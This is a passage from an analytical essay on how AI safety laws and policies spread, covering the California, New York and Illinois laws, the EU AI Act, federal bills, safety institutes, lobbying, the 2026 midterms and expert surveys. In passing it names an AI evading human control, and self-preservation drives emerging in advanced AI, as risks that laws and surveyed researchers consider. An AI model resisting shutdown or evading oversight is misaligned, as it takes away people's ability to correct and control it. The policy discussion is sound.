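| Competition | Many more people nearby had no rule (one standard deviation) | 33% lower | 26% lower |
| Imitation | The nearest bigger city had a rule | 3 times as high | Less than 1.75 times as high |
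| Coercion | The state barred local rules | 94% lower | About the same |

The last column is based on how much each effect shrank when Shipan and Volden put all four into one model. The imitation effect shrank most, because a city can also learn from a bigger neighbour. For example, if a city has a 2 percent chance of adopting a rule in a given year, the learning effect, tested alone, raises that chance to just under 3 percent, while a state ban on local rules cuts it to about 0.1 percent. This is why tobacco companies lobbied states for such bans.

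The effect of a bigger neighbour wore off quickly. Small cities imitated more and worried more about losing business, while large ones were better at learning from other cities.

The learning result is less certain than the table suggests, because Shipan and Volden measured only the opportunity to learn. Cities in one state might have adopted the same rule because opinion there was changing, although the researchers controlled for income, education, smoking rates and the year. Officials could also learn from the results of smoking bans, because it was possible to count smokers and check whether restaurants lost money. A law meant to prevent an AI catastrophe offers no such evidence for years, if ever. Officials elsewhere can find out sooner whether such a law can pass, what it costs companies and whether anyone leaves because of it.

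### From company promises to state law

The central requirement of today's AI safety laws started as a company policy. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy listing the dangerous abilities it would test its models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the precautions each would require. It promised to pause training if the precautions were not ready. The British government asked other companies for their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and OpenAI published its own framework that December.

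At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits that they would set themselves. Twenty companies eventually signed these Seoul commitments, but nobody could enforce them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the signatories on how well they kept their word. Anthropic got a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI safety rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

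California's legislature was already considering a much stronger bill, SB 1047, introduced by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It covered models that cost at least $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, the same number of operations President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had used to decide which models companies must report. Under the bill, developers would have had to write a safety plan, submit to outside audits and be able to shut a model down completely. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. European negotiators never considered going so far, and experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

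Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024 after heavy pressure from industry. He argued that rules for only the largest models would give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned a report from academic experts, who recommended transparency, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. In July, legislators added a requirement to hire outside auditors, but they removed it before the final vote, so companies only have to disclose whether they used any.

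New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was scaled back in a similar way. The early version required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. It also covered distilled models, which developers train cheaply on a larger model's output, after one from the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American officials in January 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. The final text dropped all three provisions and adopted California's threshold for which companies the law covers, annual revenue of at least $500 million.

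*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that it mirrors the California and New York laws. Illinois went further by also requiring a yearly audit by independent outsiders, and the bill passed with broad support, according to *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026).

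| Provision | SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California (2025) | RAISE Act, New York (2025) | SB 315, Illinois (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut a model down fully | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yes | Optional | Optional | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loss of control named as a risk | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
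| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Damage that counts as catastrophic | $500 million | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The provisions that survived were mostly ones that companies had already accepted. But a company now breaks the law if it ignores its own published framework, when before it only got a bad grade for ignoring its Seoul promise. The laws did not turn the promise to hold back models that are too dangerous into a fixed limit, so each company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

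Although the laws became weaker overall, they came to describe the danger of losing control of AI more as the early researchers had. SB 1047 covered serious crimes that a model commits with little human oversight. SB 53 was the first of these texts to list a model's evading human control as a separate risk, and New York and Illinois followed.

Legislators copied the figure of 10^26 operations from bill to bill, but it may no longer be useful. Trump revoked Biden's order, which had used the figure, on his first day back in office in January 2025. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that only three models exceeded it, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. No Anthropic model was on the list, although the company's Mythos model had alarmed officials in Washington a month earlier. A draft of SB 53 would have had California's attorney general recommend extending the law to smaller developers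 if they became dangerous, but legislators dropped that provision.

### Why the laws look alike

New York and Illinois clearly borrowed from California. Hochul's office presented the RAISE Act as building on California's law, and Pritzker signed a bill whose supporters described it the same way. It is less clear which of the four mechanisms was at work.

New York and Illinois can't have learned much from the effects of California's law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act less than three months after Newsom signed SB 53, and before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Illinois legislators had about five months of experience with SB 53 to draw on when they passed their bill. Experts were still weighing how California should put its law into practice in November 2026, when the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a study of the question by thirteen researchers.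 New York could have learned something about politics, though, because SB 53 had shown what a Democratic governor under pressure from the technology industry would sign.

Competition also favours copying in this case. AI companies complain about having to follow different laws in different states, and a state that adopts its neighbour's definitions adds little to their costs. These laws apply to large developers that do business in the state, so a company could not escape them by moving its head office.

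CSIS offers another explanation, that the rules evolved together because the same people kept working on them. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and, soon after the veto, began chairing the group that drafted the risk provisions of the European Union's code of practice for AI models. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both the report Newsom had commissioned and part of the European code. Lawmakers in different states coordinated. The advocacy groups overlapped and sometimes shared funders, and four companies (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta) commented on nearly all the rules. Anthropic also published a model law in July 2025 and offered it to legislators at every level of government.

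This is Granovetter's umbrella problem in another form. If the same advisers visit Sacramento and Albany, the two legislatures may pass similar laws without paying much attention to each other. The evidence for this account is good, since the names and dates are public, but the account does not explain why New York dropped its own wording for California's at the last stage, which looks like direct borrowing.

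Researchers can detect borrowing by searching bills for shared passages. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2020) compared the wording of state bills on every subject and found that legislators with similar ideologies tend to introduce bills with similar text. A newspaper investigation led by USA Today in 2019 found at least 10,000 state bills over eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from model legislation, much of it written by companies and campaign groups. CSIS compared the provisions of the AI bills rather than their wording. A passage-by-passage comparison would show how much text Illinois took from California and how much both took from Anthropic's model law, but not why legislators borrowed it.

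### Party control

Until about 2000, the best predictor of whether an American state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states had adopted it. Since then, the best predictor has been whether states controlled by the same party have adopted it. These findings come from *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025), which covers 602 state policies adopted between the 1950s and 2020.

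Their clearest example is Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. When it began in 1966, how a state voted did not predict how quickly it joined. When the Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid after 2010, Democratic states joined first and many Republican ones stayed out, although the federal government paid nearly all the cost and a larger share of people in Republican states would have benefited.

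States run by the same party might pass similar laws because their voters want the same things, so DellaVigna and Kim added survey measures of voters' opinions, along with migration between states, to their model. This cut the apparent influence of geography by nearly half but hardly changed that of party control. They also looked at states where one party took over the governorship and both legislative chambers after a period of divided government. In the last two decades, such states became more likely to pass laws associated with the winning party, but no more likely to pass bipartisan ones. DellaVigna and Kim warn that most of their findings describe patterns and do not prove causes, though the evidence from changes of government comes closer to doing so.

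If AI safety follows this pattern, the laws will spread through the states that Democrats control and then stop. The record so far is consistent with that, since Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in California, New York and Illinois when those states acted. But three states are very few, and they are among the largest and richest, which Shipan and Volden found to be typical of early adopters in any case.

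AI was not a partisan issue when it reached state legislatures. Jacobson and colleagues found support for AI rules in both parties, in their survey from the winter of 2021–22 and in the debates they studied from 2019 to 2022. This included support for regulating private companies, which usually divides the parties. The researchers identify four things that can make a new subject partisan: how people define the problem, what kind of measure they propose, who speaks for it, and which established policy area it becomes attached to. For example, a bill on police use of algorithms may revive old arguments about crime and race, while a bill on algorithms in insurance may pass with little dispute. Sponsors could choose the policy area where they expected less opposition, a tactic the researchers call subsystem shopping. Sponsors also relied on academics, whom both parties trusted as neutral.

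Jacobson and colleagues argue that this opening has since narrowed because AI became tied to issues associated with one party, lobbyists became better organised, and mild measures gave way to stricter ones that legislators found harder to agree on. The evidence for the early cooperation is better than the evidence for its decline. The researchers surveyed legislators only once, about 2 percent replied, and they studied only laws that had passed, so they could not look for party conflict in failed bills.

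According to Jacobson and colleagues' summary of a 2024 study by Parinandi and colleagues, legislators' party and ideology increasingly affected the politics of AI bills, but one-party control did not explain which states passed them. Unemployment and inflation explained more. The study covered all kinds of AI laws, most of them narrow, so its findings may not hold for laws on the most powerful models.

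Some Republicans have sponsored such bills. Sarah Lightner sponsored Michigan's pending bill, which would also require outside audits. In Utah, Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring developers to publish safety plans. Axios reported in February 2026 that the White House had told the state's legislators it firmly opposed the bill. It did not become law.

The Utah case suggests that the federal government can put pressure on states without preempting their laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict federal money for states with "onerous" ones. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois went ahead the following summer. A Republican legislator may have much more to lose by defying Trump than a Democratic governor does. Such pressure could therefore make AI safety laws look like a Democratic cause even where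 Republicans would otherwise support them.

### Europe, the safety institutes and the summits

The same four mechanisms operate between countries, though in that context researchers often call imitation "emulation". *Transnational diffusion* reviews the evidence for each and treats diffusion as happening because governments depend on one another.

The European Union (EU) was the first large jurisdiction to regulate powerful AI models by law. Its AI Act had been under negotiation since 2021, and ChatGPT's success led negotiators to add rules for models that can do many different tasks. The act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties apply to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026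 that about 18 models met this threshold, compared with three under the state laws. The EU's AI Office can also apply the duties to a smaller model that it considers dangerous, which addresses the problem Newsom had raised in his veto.

The act does not explain how to carry out these duties. Companies, academics and campaigners worked out the details in a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Most of the large American developers signed it, but Meta refused. The drafters fought over outside evaluation, as legislators had in California and New York. Industry said that requiring it went beyond the act. Bengio replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final code requires outside evaluation but lets a company skip it if the model resembles one already accepted as safe, or if the company can't find qualified evaluators.

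The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide spread of European rules the "Brussels effect", which happens because companies often find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere. CSIS doubts that this explains the American state laws, because the first influential text was Biden's executive order, which European negotiators themselves used as a reference point. CSIS seems right about where the ideas came from, but a developer that already prepares a safety framework for the EU spends little more to publish one for California, and so has less reason to fight the state law. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also sets safety duties by computing power, using the American threshold of 10^26 operations.

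AI safety institutes spread faster than the laws did. Rishi Sunak announced Britain's in October 2023, and Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, announced an American one within a week. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada had theirs by the end of 2024, and governments agreed at the Seoul summit to link the institutes in a network. This looks more like imitation than learning, since the later governments copied the name and purpose before anyone could judge whether the first institutes had made AI safer. Once an institute existed, its staff could learn from the others, for example by using the testing software that the British institute released for free.

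In 2025 the American and British institutes both dropped "safety" from their names, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both continued to test models. In 2026 CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June Trump signed an order that set up a wider but still voluntary version of this arrangement.

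The summits changed more. CSIS describes them as moving from safety to sovereignty, investment and AI adoption. At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The Seoul summit produced the company commitments. At the Paris summit, renamed the AI Action Summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Britain and the United States refused to sign the final declaration. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit.

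Competition is the most likely reason. Host governments want companies to build data centres on their territory, and talk of catastrophe does not help attract them. The change of government in Washington also mattered, because other countries had less reason to prepare safety agreements that the United States was unlikely to sign. Yet during the same months legislators in California and New York were writing laws that covered loss of control, so the summits alone did not show how concerned policymakers were.

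### Proposals in Washington and London

Rules can also spread upwards, from cities to states or from states to a national government. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical*, Shipan found that local antismoking rules led to state laws where the state had a professional legislature and strong health advocates. An earlier study by Shipan and Volden found that in other states, local rules made a state law less likely, perhaps because they relieved the pressure on state politicians.

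The US Congress has professional staff and many advocates for AI safety, and federal bills have drawn on the state laws, but those bills have moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

An early draft of a federal framework, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Part of that work became the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It combined published safety information, incident reports and outside audits, all of which states had tried.

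By early December there were three serious proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
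| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Testing, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before any advanced model is released | Government safety standards, and liability for unintended harm to others |
| Status, early December 2026 | Revised bill | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |

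The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and the draft about two weeks later. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require people to keep overseeing AI research, so in practice CAISI could forbid a company to let AI systems do all of its AI research. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues, who welcome all three bills, call that a very long wait given how fast AI is improving.

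None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. That may affect the spread of AI rules more than anything the bills would require, because Illinois could keep its audits and other states could go further. In the cities Shipan and Volden studied, preemption sharply reduced local adoption. The lack of preemption may also explain why the bills have little Republican support. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, had not signed on to Trahan's revision by early December, though Trahan said they were still talking. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor.

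Some ideas that legislators dropped from state bills have returned in Congress. The shutdown bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran revives a duty from SB 1047 that no state has adopted since.

The White House has taken a voluntary route. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that committed them to safety practices. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they must hire outside auditors by 31 December and meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. Industry opposition had removed compulsory audits from SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Companies may have found audits easier to accept once Illinois required them anyway, and a voluntary promise leaves companies freer to choose the terms.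 If they break the promise, the likely penalty is embarrassment, as it was after Seoul.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Reason magazine described in November 2026 in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal AI department. Congress has not passed it. Casar now describes a ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for 2027. This narrower ban is close to what CAISI could order under the SAFE AI Act, so the two approaches may be more alike than their names suggest.

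In Britain, Alex Sobel's bill against superintelligence has not become law either, and backbenchers' bills rarely do without government support. Campaigners such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute probably influenced the two countries' proposed bans more than the proposals influenced each other.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the prime minister's office, lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. All but the last resemble measures that California, New York and Illinois have already passed or debated. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill,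 which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. Waiting protects Britain from regulating alone, but it also makes any British law depend on the G20, which includes both the United States and China and normally acts by consensus.

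## Why safety measures lag behind concern

Andy Burnham's plan to wait for the G20 is fairly typical of how governments have responded to advanced AI risk. By December 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters they were worried about AI, and legislators in several countries had repeated the warnings. Yet the American state laws mainly require companies to publish and follow their own safety plans, and no country has a law that stops anyone from building more capable systems. Some of the delay comes from the kind of measures that safety requires, and would remain even if every legislator agreed on the danger.

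### What makes a measure easy to adopt

Everett Rogers, whose five stages describe how a person comes to adopt something new, also asked why some innovations spread faster than others. He found that five perceived attributes accounted for about half or more of the difference:

- Relative advantage is how much better the innovation seems than what it replaces.
- Compatibility is how well it fits people's values, experience and needs.
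- Complexity is how hard it seems to understand and use. Unlike the other four, it slows adoption.
- Trialability is how easily people can try it on a small scale.
- Observability is how easily others can see the results.

Hybrid corn did well on most of these. A farmer could plant a few acres and measure the harvest in the autumn, and his neighbours could see how the crop did.

Rogers contrasted such products with preventive innovations, which people adopt now to avoid a harm that might come later. Examples include seat belts, vaccines and boiling water in Los Molinas. These innovations spread slowly because the reward is delayed and hard to notice. Someone who avoids the harm can't tell whether the precaution was the reason, because the harm might never have happened anyway.

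Suppose a rule halves the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years, from 10 percent to 5 percent. Out of 100 imaginary versions of the decade, ten would have a catastrophe without the rule, and five would have one with it. With the rule, 95 would be quiet, but only five of those because of it. A voter looking back on a quiet decade would therefore be right to think there was only about a 5 percent chance that the rule had prevented a catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened anyway, the rule would look like a failure. Few politicians would choose to be remembered for such a rule, even though it halved the danger.

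All AI safety rules have this problem, some more than others. The table shows scores for a transparency law like California's SB 53 and a ban on superintelligence like the one Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed.

| Attribute | Transparency law | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Modest. Officials learn more, but companies can still build what they like. | Very large if the danger is real, negative if it is not. The costs start at once. |
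| Compatibility | High. Companies already publish safety plans, and other industries report accidents. | Low. It conflicts with the aim of staying ahead of China and with the companies' business plans. |
| Complexity | Low. A company publishes a plan, follows it and reports incidents. | High. Legislators must define a system that nobody has built and find out who is building it. |
| Trialability | High. One state can try it on a few companies and amend it later. | Low. A ban in one state or country may only move the work elsewhere. |
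| Observability | Medium. Others can read the plans and see whether companies leave, but not whether anyone is safer. | Low. Success looks the same as if nobody had been able to build the system. |

Three states have passed the first kind of law, and nobody has passed the second. But these scores are a judgement, and anyone who knows the outcome can easily choose scores to match it. The history of human cloning is a useful check on them. Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997, and by January 1998 European governments were signing a protocol against cloning people. Nobody had cloned a person, and the results of a successful ban would have been just as invisible as those of a ban on superintelligence. But the cloning ban fitted most people's moral views, and hardly any company stood to lose money from it. So a ban on something that does not exist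 can spread quickly if it is compatible enough with people's existing values and financial interests.

### Lawmakers' time and horizons

Even a simple measure needs someone with the time and a reason to draft it. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology to find out what stops officials from preparing for disasters. The interviewees came from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations, the European Commission, campaign groups and companies. The interviews ran from late 2019 into 2020, so the Covid-19 pandemic began partway through.

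Most interviewees thought that governments were badly prepared and would act only after a disaster. One adviser said in late 2019 that the United States had changed how it thought about threats only after 11 September 2001, and feared the same would happen with pandemics. The adviser added that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because officials regard each emergency as an unpredictable exception. Another interviewee said that when a health ministry asks the treasury for money for "preparedness", the treasury asks what return it will get, and nobody has a standard answer.

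The interviewees disagreed about how much of this is deliberate. Some blamed incentives, since officials are under pressure from the daily news, rival agencies and the governments that fund them. A former government researcher thought lawmakers were overloaded and compared them to "single parents with three jobs". Extra staff would help an overloaded legislator but would do little for one who expects to leave office before the danger arrives. The parliamentarians whom ControlAI briefed seem more like the overloaded legislator, as many had hardly heard the argument before.

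One interviewee persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to take one part of the subject seriously. The aide changed a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to ethics research. According to the interviewee, the member neither cared about the issue nor understood it. Congress can thus adopt a rule with almost no belief behind it, if the change is small and a staff member has time to work on it.

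Nathan and Hyams do not claim that their 16 interviewees, found partly through trusted contacts, represent policymakers in general. The interviews also took place two years before ChatGPT. But time pressure has probably grown since then, because AI now advances faster. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, report an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year. Legislatures have not sped up to match. A law that takes a year to pass and another 18 months to take effect, as most of the proposed SAFE AI Act would, has to deal with models that nobody had seen when it was written.

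### What AI experts disagree about

Officials who find time to consult experts get conflicting answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a late 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most respondents also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

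The estimates were not very stable. Respondents asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, gave a median of 5 percent. Others, asked how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI systems, gave a median of 10 percent. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so many researchers were probably making rough guesses. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part, and they answered before the events that alarmed Washington in 2026.

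For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and 111 replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. Field asked how well they knew eight technical terms, four from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements.

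| Statement | Agreed (%) |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43 |
| AI that outperforms the best scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35 |
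| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17 |

The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool people can control, so they tended to think the risks were overstated and an off switch would be enough. Others expected AI systems to act as agents with drives of their own. Overall, 43 percent called the risks overstated and 77 percent said researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth of respondents agreed with both. That group matters most for a legislator because its members doubt the worst predictions but still think the subject deserves work.

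Field found that experts who knew less about AI safety also worried less. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Sixty-three percent of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term covers Nick Bostrom's point that staying switched on helps a system achieve almost any goal.

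Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. But people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature, which would produce the same link between familiarity and concern. The link was also weak, as knowing about instrumental convergence accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. Part of it may come from the ten or so safety researchers surveyed, most of whom were from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

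Field's experiment was a better test. He randomly assigned respondents to read a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of two other warnings, or a Wired article that did not mention catastrophe. He could not distinguish the effect of any warning on opinions from chance. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each text, so he would probably have missed all but a large effect. If a short text barely moves experts, though, legislators should not expect experts to agree soon.

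### The fear of acting alone

Companies and governments that accept the danger can still hold back from safety measures because each fears what the others will do. A campaign group director told Nathan and Hyams that a country that regulates a technology alone may only encourage companies to leave. President Trump bluntly expressed the fear of losing to China when he posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026 (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*).

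Whether the sides can overcome this fear depends on how dangerous each thinks the race is. The table gives invented values for one company's outcomes, where higher numbers are better.

| The company's choice | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if its leaders think racing is fairly safe | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if its leaders think racing is very dangerous | 2 | 1 |

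If a company's leaders think racing is fairly safe, the company does better by racing whatever its rival does (its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races). Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and only a penalty for racing would change the company's choice. If the leaders think racing is very dangerous, they would rather slow down, but only if the rival does too. In this example, slowing down is the better choice when they think the rival is more likely than not to do the same. They need a way to check on the rival, and an outside inspector might be enough.

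If Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk meant it when they called for a slowdown in September, they should welcome rules that let companies verify one another's conduct. None of them stopped first. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes two critics who think one of them should have. Daniel Kokotajlo said that Amodei ought to lead if he believed in leading by example. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, wanted Anthropic or OpenAI to stop immediately, although he conceded that a pause by one company could not last long.

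Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and in November it sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Shareholders who paid that price expect growth, so Anthropic would find it very hard to justify a pause to them if competitors kept going.

### Lobbying and the 2026 midterms

Companies that fear falling behind also have a reason to oppose rules, and they have far better access to officials than their critics do. In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Industry took part in 84 of them, civil society in 12 and academics in one. Industry lobbying preceded the veto of California's SB 1047 and the removal of compulsory audits from the state laws that followed.

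In the United States, companies and their owners can spend unlimited sums on elections through super PACs, which can campaign for or against candidates but may not give them money. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation of AI and national rules that override state laws, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that took credit when Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, lost his Senate seat in 2024. A group with that reputation can influence legislators without spending anything, because they know it might campaign against them.

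AI super PACs on both sides of the debate over safeguards spent $79 million on contests for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, the largest network in favor of stronger safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic.

| Spending | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future against Alex Bores, Democratic primary, New York | Over $8.1 million | Bores lost |
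| Public First for Bores | About $15 million | Bores lost |
| Super PACs linked to Leading the Future for Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina Senate race | $4.8 million | Graham lost |
| Leading the Future in the general election as a whole | About $10 million | Most of it went to safe seats |

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, but his defeat was at best an unclear warning to other legislators against regulating AI. His supporters outspent Leading the Future, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation". Shortly before election day, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

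Leading the Future was also running short of support. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group received no new donations in the third quarter and had spent $28.4 million by mid-October. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million after a backlash from his staff. The group even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, the Republican who co-sponsored the shutdown bill.

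By then, safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The donors included researchers at AI companies. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he started giving because he did not want fear of a rich opponent to keep politicians from speaking.

Both sides have reasons to exaggerate what their money achieved. Fairshake's supporters advertised a 92 percent win rate in 2026, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the group won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Tomorrow Together, a safety group, won all six races it spent on, according to *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). That record also calls for caution, because Democrats won almost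 everywhere in the midterms, so a group that mostly opposed Republicans would have done well whatever it said about AI. In the closest races, most Republicans lost whichever side of the AI industry's fight had backed them.

The results are weak evidence that industry money decides elections. They don't rule out that it delayed laws before November, because there is no record of the bills that legislators were too afraid to introduce. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less from now on. If he is right, and this fear was an important cause of delay, the next Congress should move noticeably faster than the last.

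### The case for waiting

Some people think governments are right to move slowly. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, made this case in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), three months after that year's pause letter. He argues against the precautionary principle, under which developers must show that a technology is safe before they may use it. Refusing permission, he says, can mean lost products, higher prices and fewer jobs. He adds that developers learn by trial and error, and cites historians who blame regulation for slowing that learning in nuclear power and aviation.

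Thierer thinks that fear leads people to propose especially bad rules. His example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that governments should be willing to destroy data centres by airstrike. He warns that global controls could endanger people by setting countries against one another, requiring mass surveillance or blocking technologies that would reduce other risks. He also thinks bans and pauses are futile, since many countries will not give up a capability that their adversaries are developing. He accepts that some uses, such as pervasive police facial recognition, may need precautions. For other uses, he prefers informal norms, professional standards and constant contact between governments.

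The policy writer Dean Ball takes superintelligence more seriously but worries that early rules will lock in mistakes and that the US government is too incompetent and self-interested to enforce strict rules well. Some evidence supports him. Legislators copied the same computing threshold from bill to bill, and very few models exceed it.

The simplest argument against relying on trial and error is that it works only when people survive their errors and can correct them. Both sides accept that rules have costs, so most of the dispute is about how likely a disaster is. Suppose a rule would cost the economy $10 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if that chance is above 2 percent, because half of 2 percent of $1 trillion is $10 billion. Two people who agree on everything else should therefore disagree about the rule if one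 puts the chance at 0.1 percent and the other at 10 percent. The calculation is harder when the disaster is extinction, because no later generation can learn from the mistake.

Thierer's objections apply much more strongly to a ban than to a transparency law, which blocks no product and gives officials the information they would need to avoid bad rules later. His preferred alternative has also since been tried, in the Seoul commitments, and the leading developers got mediocre grades for keeping them.

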